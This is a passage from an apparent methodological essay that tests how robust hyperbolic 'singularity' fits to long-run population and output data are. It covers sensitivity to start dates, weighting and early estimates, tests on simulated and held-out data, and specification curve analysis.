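| 1 CE | Interval | 1.41 | 6.15% | 2002 | 2031 |

The exponent ranges from a value that implies almost exponential growth to well above the B = 1 of Kremer's theory, and the dates span more than five thousand years. Changing the data source has a much smaller effect. Kremer's figures for the same dates, with 900 million people in 1800 instead of the 1820 figure, give exponents of 0.68, 0.53 and 1.35 with equal weights and 0.48, 0.11 and 1.46 with interval weights.

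Most of the spread in the dates comes from the fitted growth rates. If we use the actual growth rate instead, the latest date falls from 7550 to 2483, and the other five all lie between 2031 and 2110. The 7550 date isn't a reasonable forecast, because it comes from a line that puts growth in 1990 at 0.15% a year, less than a tenth of the actual rate.

Moving the start from 10,000 to 5000 BCE removes one data point, a growth rate of 0.0045%. The next growth rate is 16 times higher, although the population at the start of its interval is only a quarter larger. Matching both would take an exponent of about 12, so no sensible curve can pass near both points. Including the first point makes the fitted line start lower and climb more steeply. With equal weights, dropping it lowers B from 0.68 to 0.53. The lower B alone would lengthen the wait from 101 years to 131, and the lower fitted growth rate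 adds another 46 years.

The same deletion has a larger effect with interval weights, lowering B from 0.49 to 0.12, because the first two intervals have 83% of the total weight. Garfinkel's weighted regressions depended on the same interval, as described in the section on weighting.

With the first interval removed, the interval from 5000 BCE to the year 1 has 72% of the weight and the following millennium has 14%. From the first of these to the second, the starting population rises 34-fold but growth falls from 0.070% to 0.046% a year, so a line through those two points alone would slope downwards. The modern intervals raise the slope of the fitted line slightly above zero, but they have so little weight that it predicts growth of only 0.14% a year for 1950 to 1990, when actual growth was 1.84%.

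Starting in the year 1 removes the other ancient growth rate, and B jumps to 1.33 or 1.41. Between the first remaining interval and the last, the growth rate rises 40-fold while the starting population rises 15-fold, which requires an exponent above 1. With equal weights, the deleted point influenced the fitted line unusually strongly because every other point lay far to its right. Moving its log growth rate by one unit would have moved the line at that point by 0.81.

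The fitted growth rate of 5% in 1990 is also an extrapolation. The regression pairs the 1950 population with average growth between 1950 and 1990, which it fits well at 1.9%. By 1990 the population had roughly doubled, and with an exponent of 1.33, doubling the population multiplies the fitted growth rate by about 2.5. The predicted singularity did not occur in 2005, the date this fit gives, or in 2002.

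### How firm are the driving points?

The early population estimates matter most to the fit and are also the least certain. The U.S. Census Bureau's table of historical estimates gives ranges of 1 to 10 million people for 10,000 BCE, 5 to 20 million for 5000 BCE, and 170 to 400 million for the year 1.

Changing only the figure for 10,000 BCE, with equal weights and all nine intervals, produces these exponents:

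| Population in 10,000 BCE | B |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 0.43 |
| 4 million | 0.68 |
| 4.9 million | 0.90 |
| 5 million or more | impossible to calculate |

The result in the last row comes from using logarithms. If the population was already 5 million in 10,000 BCE, its growth rate over the next five millennia was zero, which has no logarithm. As the estimate for 10,000 BCE approaches 5 million from below, the log growth rate falls towards minus infinity and pulls down the left-hand end of the fitted line. Near 5 million, a difference of 100,000 people therefore affects the fit more than a difference of a million lower in the range.

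The population figure for the year 1 causes just as much trouble. Replacing 168 million with Biraben's 255 million raises B from 1.33 to 1.96 in the equal-weight fit that starts in that year. Any figure above 265 million would make growth over the next thousand years negative, and a log regression can't use negative growth. Mixing two authors' series exaggerates the problem somewhat, but Biraben's own figures, as the Census Bureau lists them, also give negative growth, falling from 255 million in the year 1 to 206 million in 400.

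### Which population belongs to an interval?

All six fits pair a growth rate with the population at the start of its interval. This causes little error over a decade, but between 5000 BCE and the year 1 population rose from 5 million to 168 million. The average growth rate over those five millennia is a poor estimate of how fast a population of 5 million was growing.

An obvious alternative is the geometric mean of the two endpoints, √(5 × 168), or 29 million. With equal weights and a start in 5000 BCE, using geometric means for every interval raises B from 0.53 to 0.76 and moves the singularity from 2167 to 2079, even though the growth rates and weights are unchanged.

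The hyperbolic law can show which choice is closer. As the first section showed, P^(−B) falls in a straight line. If population goes from P₀ to P₁ over an interval, the average growth rate must therefore be

s × B × ln(P₁/P₀) / (P₀^(−B) − P₁^(−B))

With B = 0.53, average growth between 5000 BCE and the year 1 should be 2.2 times the growth rate at the starting population but 0.87 times the rate at the geometric mean population, so the starting population is the worse approximation here. Fitting the exact expression, which a spreadsheet's solver can do, gives B = 0.69 and a date of 2104.

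Kremer noticed the same problem, but there it raised the estimate. In a version of the main regression with mostly 200-year intervals, each extra billion people adds 1.11 percentage points to annual growth, about twice the full-sample figure. Kremer attributes the increase to growth having more time to speed up within the longer intervals. Growth in that version is highest in the last interval, from 1800 to 1990, so pairing its average growth with the small population of 1800 makes the line too steep. In the ten-figure refit, the biggest rise comes at the beginning, so the same mistake makes the line too flat.

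Geometric means also have a drawback. A run of good harvests raises both the growth rate and the population at the end of the interval, which moves that interval's point up and to the right on the graph. This creates some upward slope even if growth doesn't depend on population.

Finer data are a better solution. Roodman's table has six more figures between 5000 BCE and the year 1, which split the long interval into seven. Adding them gives a B of 0.51 using starting populations and 0.52 using geometric means, so the choice between the two hardly matters any more. Both are close to the original 0.53, but that is partly luck, because equal weighting now counts the ancient period as seven observations instead of one.

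### Why the published estimates vary less

Roodman's four fits to world output give exponents from 0.43 to 0.63 and median dates from 2041 to 2073. Kremer's exponents for population range from 0.91 to 1.43. Both exponent ranges are much narrower than 0.12 to 1.41.

The main reason is the log scale, on which a given proportional error in a growth rate counts equally at every date. Kremer fits growth rates without taking logs, and argues that the error in the growth rate between 300,000 and 25,000 BCE is probably smaller in absolute terms than the error between 1600 and 1650. The earlier rate was tiny, so its absolute error can be small even if its proportional error is enormous.

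Choosing s and B to minimise squared errors in the growth rates, rather than in their logs, gives an exponent between 1.26 and 1.28 and a singularity in about 2007 for all six combinations of start date and weights. The start date makes little difference because the ancient growth rates are too close to zero to have much influence on this fit. The agreement is therefore not evidence that the ancient data support an exponent of 1.27.

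Taking logs of the growth rate also makes interval weights inappropriate. Those weights assume that errors in the growth rate have a variance proportional to 1/Δt, where Δt is the interval's length. Kremer's tests on the full population series roughly support this, with no significant additional effect of the date. But an error in the log growth rate is roughly the original error divided by the growth rate, g, so the matching weight is g²Δt. That would give 1950 to 1990 about 1,350 times the weight of 10,000 to 5000 BCE, whereas interval weights give it 1/125 of the weight. The interval-weighted rows in the table are therefore best read as showing the problem with combining two choices that are reasonable individually.

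The published fits also use more data and a narrower set of start dates. Kremer uses 37 growth rates and Roodman's preferred output fit uses 35, so deleting one usually changes the fit less. None of Roodman's four output fits starts later than 10,000 BCE. The refits that start in 10,000 BCE have a narrower range of exponents, from 0.49 to 0.68.

Adding more data to the log regression would create a new problem, though. In Roodman's table, population is the same in 200, 400 and 500. It is also the same in 1200 and 1300, and lower in 1400. The growth rate over those four intervals is zero or negative, so it has no usable logarithm. The ten dates avoid this only because each period of stagnation is part of a longer interval in which population grew.

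Roodman's diffusion model can use those intervals because it allows for random shocks, which the ten-figure refit leaves out. Its results for population, B = 0.56 and a median date of 2175, are close to the 0.53 and 2167 of the equal-weight refit from 5000 BCE. The match is mostly coincidence, since pairing growth with a different population was enough to move that refit to 0.76 and 2079.

The standard errors give little indication of how much the exponent depends on the start date. The usual formula gives standard errors of 0.14, 0.18 and 0.10 for the three equal-weight exponents, in the order of the table. The estimates for 5000 BCE and the year 1 differ by 0.80, more than four times the larger of their standard errors, even though the two fits differ by only one growth rate.

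## Testing the procedure on simulated and held-out data

A model can describe the wrong process even if its fitted exponent stays similar under every change of data, dates and weights. To check for this, researchers can run the same procedure on simulated data whose growth law is known, or fit the model to part of the record and see how well it predicts the rest.

### A positive exponent from a single jump

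In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel describes a history with no growth before 1700 and steady growth of 2% a year afterwards. Growth speeds up only once, yet a regression on the full sample gives a growth exponent, B, significantly above zero.

The economy is larger at every date after 1700 than at any date before it, so a single jump in the growth rate shows up in the regression as an effect of size. The same thing happens in the two-rate population example in the section on start and end dates.

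A rough calculation shows how convincing the false result can look. Suppose this imaginary economy has figures for the same dates as Roodman's preferred output series, with 23 intervals before 1700 and 12 after. Fitting growth = s × y^B by least squares, with equal weights and the size at the start of each interval, gives these results:

| Sample | B | Standard error | Singularity date |
|---|---|---|---|
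| 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 2124 |
| 1 CE to 2019 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 2141 |
| 10,000 BCE to 2000 | 0.38 | 0.07 | 2096 |

All three exponents are about five or six standard errors above zero, and dropping the first ten thousand years hardly changes B. Many people would call that robust, but this economy will never reach a singularity, because its growth rate stays at 2%. Adding 19 years of data pushes the predicted date back by 28 years, since the acceleration that the curve predicts never arrives. (Roodman's real date moved back by 16 years over the same period.)

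Fitting the two periods separately would reveal the mistake. A robustness check that always includes the industrial era therefore can't show whether growth was already accelerating before it. Roodman's alternative samples, the swap to DeLong's series and the shifts in the early figures all have this limitation, though they are useful for showing how much the estimates move if a single power law holds.

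Roodman also formally tests a version of the diffusion model with a constant expected growth rate, and rejects it in all four samples with p-values below 0.001. But the growth rate changes in the step-change history too, so this result doesn't rule out a jump. Garfinkel similarly notes that Roodman mostly compares hyperbolic growth with a constant rate throughout history, while Garfinkel's own study compares it with a step change around the Industrial Revolution.

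### Looking for runs of errors

Roodman replied to such examples that a test for correlated errors can expose a wrong curve, and added that Kremer did check whether the errors were independent. Garfinkel answered that the criticism was aimed at the regressions of growth on population, not at Kremer's tests of the errors.

Roodman is right that the step-change fit would fail. In the full sample above, the fitted growth rate is too high in all 23 intervals before 1700, too low in the next eight, and too high again in the four after 1980. Random shocks would hide some of this pattern in real data, but probably not all of it.

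For the diffusion model, the corresponding checks are the two percentile tests described earlier for the income series, one for even spread and one for independence. These are the p-values that Roodman reports for the four output fits:

| Start | Data after 1950 | Even spread | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | Yearly | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| 1 million BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.488 | 0.003 |
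| 10,000 BCE | Yearly | 0.005 | below 0.001 |
| 10,000 BCE | Ten-yearly | 0.489 | 0.007 |

The ten-yearly fits pass the first test, which compares the share of observations below each percentile with the share expected there. But the test has little power in samples this small. The largest gap between the two shares has to reach about 23 percentage points with 35 observations, or 14 with 97, before the test rejects the model at the 5% level.

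All four fits, including the preferred one, fail the independence test. The order of the errors suggests what is wrong. In the preferred fit, the percentiles rise steadily through 1820, 1870 and 1913, then fall at every observation from 1960 onwards. If the seven observations since 1960 were independent, the chance of a strictly falling sequence would be 1 in 5,040. That figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because other striking patterns would also have attracted attention.

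The step-change fit has similar errors, with growth above the curve early in the industrial era and below it at the end. These errors are some evidence for a jump. However, a hyperbolic process that stopped accelerating in the 1960s would also produce falling percentiles afterwards, though it wouldn't explain the high observations in the 19th century. Roodman accepts that growth accelerations "may be best seen as episodic", but doubts that this makes a future explosion much less likely.

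The finding that most observations lie between the 40th and 60th percentiles is weaker evidence for the model than it sounds. Those percentiles come from simulations that all start in 10,000 BCE, not from predictions that start at the previous observation. An economy close to the middle of the simulations in one century will usually be close to the middle in the next, so these observations aren't 35 separate successes. Roodman also chose the parameters to fit this same history.

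### Can the method recover a known exponent?

An unreliable fitting method can give bad estimates even when the model is good, so Roodman tested the method on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552, the value from the preferred fit.

Each simulation starts with output of $1.6 billion, the figure for 10,000 BCE, and moves forward in steps of a tenth of a year. It ends when output reaches $100 trillion or after 25,000 years. Roodman takes 36 observations from it, with the same relative spacing as the real ones. If a simulated economy reaches $100 trillion in about half the time that the real series covers, for example, its last observations are five years apart instead of ten. Roodman fits each set of observations both by maximum likelihood and by the nonlinear least squares that Kremer used, with interval weights.

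| | Maximum likelihood | Nonlinear least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Fits that converged | 97.1% | 98.8% |
| Average error in B | −0.0008 | +0.019 |
| Standard deviation of B | 0.05 | 0.136 |

Maximum likelihood is much more precise than least squares, with about a seventh of the variance, which is like having seven times as much data. Least squares is only slightly biased, so the inconsistent assumptions that Roodman criticises in Kremer's method mainly make its estimates less precise.

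(The paper gives two different accounts of the number of simulations. The text says 10,000, while a footnote says that Roodman generated 1,222 and kept 1,000, discarding those in which the economy ended smaller than it began. The p-value of 0.13 for the maximum likelihood bias fits 10,000 much better, since 1,000 would give about 0.6. Under the preferred fit, hardly any economies should shrink over 25,000 years, so the footnote may describe an earlier run.)

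The simulation shows that maximum likelihood works well if the diffusion model is true. Roodman says that theory guarantees the method's efficiency in that case, and that the simulation mainly measures how much precision the method adds. The simulation doesn't show how the method would perform on data from a different process, such as one with a single jump.

The results suggest an indirect test of the diffusion model. For population, Kremer's weighted least squares gives B = 1.03, while Roodman's maximum likelihood gives 0.56. If the model were true, least squares should give about 0.58, with a standard deviation of around 0.14, so Kremer's estimate is more than three standard deviations too high. The comparison is imperfect because the simulation was of output, not population, and Kremer's data start earlier and end in 1990. Still, a gap this large suggests that the real data differ from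 the simulated data in a way that affects the two methods differently.

A more demanding simulation would generate histories with a jump and random shocks, fit the diffusion model to them, and record how often the estimate of B was significantly positive and how often the independence test detected the error. The reverse test matters too, because Christiano found that two spliced exponentials can also fit data from a continuous but noisy process. A good fit from either kind of model is therefore weak evidence until someone has checked how well that model fits data generated by the other.

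### Predicting the next observation

The percentile tests above use parameters fitted to the whole series, including the observations being tested. Because the fit includes the Industrial Revolution, that period will look less surprising than it would have to someone fitting the model in 1700.

Roodman refits the model for each observation using only the earlier ones, so that the figure being tested doesn't influence the fit. He then runs 10,000 simulations from the last earlier observation to the date of the one being tested, and finds where the actual figure falls among the simulated ones. The simulations vary the parameters as well as the random shocks, because the parameter estimates are uncertain with so little data.

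The pattern is the same as before but stronger. Observations from the first century of the Industrial Revolution are high, and those since 1960 are low. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 has a p-value of about 0.1.

A one-in-ten event is only mildly surprising by itself, and some of the 35 observations should be at least that unusual. The bigger problem is that the high observations cluster together, and so do the low ones. When the economy grows faster than predicted, refitting the model only partly corrects for it, so the next observation is high as well. After 1960, the model keeps predicting an acceleration, and each new observation falls short.

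A history with one jump would produce the same sequence of errors. A model fitted to the slow period would underestimate growth just after the jump. Later fits would treat the jump as the start of an acceleration and overestimate growth from then on. So the held-out results somewhat favour a jump, though there are too few to be decisive.

These results also provide very little evidence about growth before industrialization. The fits often fail to converge for the earliest observations and become stable only around 1500. That leaves about 15 usable predictions, only three of them for dates before 1820. The test therefore can't check whether the hyperbola would have predicted growth in the farming era, the period when the rival theories disagree most.

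Runs of errors also make the forecasts too confident. As Christiano points out, the model understates the variance because it treats successive doublings of the economy as independent. Errors that persist accumulate over several doublings instead of tending to cancel out, so the range of possible singularity dates gets wider in both directions.

### Standard errors and the spread between fits

The preferred fit has a standard error of about 0.05 for B and eight years for the median singularity date. These standard errors describe how much the estimates would vary if the same process produced another history and researchers observed it at similar intervals. The simulation supports the standard error for B, since the maximum likelihood estimates of B had a standard deviation of 0.05.

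Standard errors leave out the choices that researchers make. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, write that such decisions "certainly involve variability not reflected by standard errors". Roodman's four combinations of start date and data spacing show this variability, with a standard deviation of 0.08 for the exponents and 14 years for the median dates. Both are considerably larger than the corresponding standard errors for the preferred fit.

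If the two sources of uncertainty were independent, combining them would give standard errors of about 0.10 for B and 16 years for the date, twice the published ones. These estimates are rough because the four samples were hand-picked, not drawn at random from the reasonable choices, and share most of their data. The estimates probably understate the total uncertainty, since all four samples use the same output series, last year and growth law. Across these four fits and Roodman's other fits to output, the median dates range from 2022 to 2073, while the standard error for the preferred fit implies a 95% range of 2031 to 2063.

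The failed independence tests are a reason to widen even the first component. If successive errors have a correlation of ρ, a standard error for an average that assumes independence is too small by a factor of roughly √((1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, 35 observations contain about as much information as 12 independent ones. Applying the same factor to the preferred fit would raise the standard errors to about 0.09 for B and 14 years for the date.

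More data of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but not the spread between specifications. For example, using yearly figures after 1950 lowers the standard error of B from 0.049 to 0.042 but moves B by more than twice the original standard error.

### Reporting every reasonable fit

A researcher can run all the reasonable fits and report them together instead of presenting one preferred fit. In the method from *Specification curve analysis*, the researcher first lists the specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant, then plots all the results so that readers can see which decisions matter, and finally tests the whole set jointly. Simonsohn and his coauthors applied it to three published findings, about discrimination against people with distinctively Black names and about whether hurricanes with female names have different effects. One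 finding was robust, one was weak and one wasn't robust at all.

Multiverse analysis is closely related to specification curve analysis. According to *Specification Curve Analysis*, an entry in FORRT's glossary of research methods, the two differ in the graphs they use and in whether they apply formal inference to the results.

For Roodman's output series, the first step might use three start years (1 million, 10,000 and 5000 BCE), four end years (1700, 1960, 2000 and 2019) and two spacings after 1950. That makes 24 combinations, of which 21 are distinct because the spacing after 1950 doesn't affect a series that ends in 1700. Roodman reports the exponents for five of these, all ending in 2000 or later. The held-out test already required fits that end in 1700 and 1960, so publishing their exponents would supply some of the most useful missing results.

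Adding other series takes more care, because series that share the same early population figures shouldn't count as separate specifications. Statistical validity also rules out some combinations of individually reasonable choices, such as interval weights in a regression on the logarithm of growth.

For each fit, the table or graph should show B, its standard error, the fitted and actual growth rates in the last year, the singularity date and the results of the error tests. The growth rates should be shown separately because the singularity date can stay the same when B and the fitted growth rate move in opposite directions. The fits should also be grouped by whether they include data after 1700. As the step-change example shows, 18 positive exponents from samples that cross 1700 could all reflect a single jump, and the three from samples that stop there would be more informative about earlier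 acceleration.

The joint test then compares the whole set of results with those expected if the hypothesis were false. The Association for Psychological Science's *Run All the Models! Dealing With Data Analytic Flexibility* describes a birth-order study in which about 10% of the specifications gave a significant effect. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers randomly shuffled birth order to create 500 datasets with no real effect, and compared the specification curve from the real data with the curves from the shuffled data.

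A researcher could test the procedure by running all 21 fits on several hundred simulated histories, each with a jump in growth around 1700 and realistic random shocks that persist to some degree. If these histories often produced exponents as high as the real ones, the real exponents would not be evidence of acceleration before the jump. Shuffling growth rates between dates would be the wrong test because it would remove the rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which both sides accept, so the real data would easily produce higher exponents than the shuffled data.
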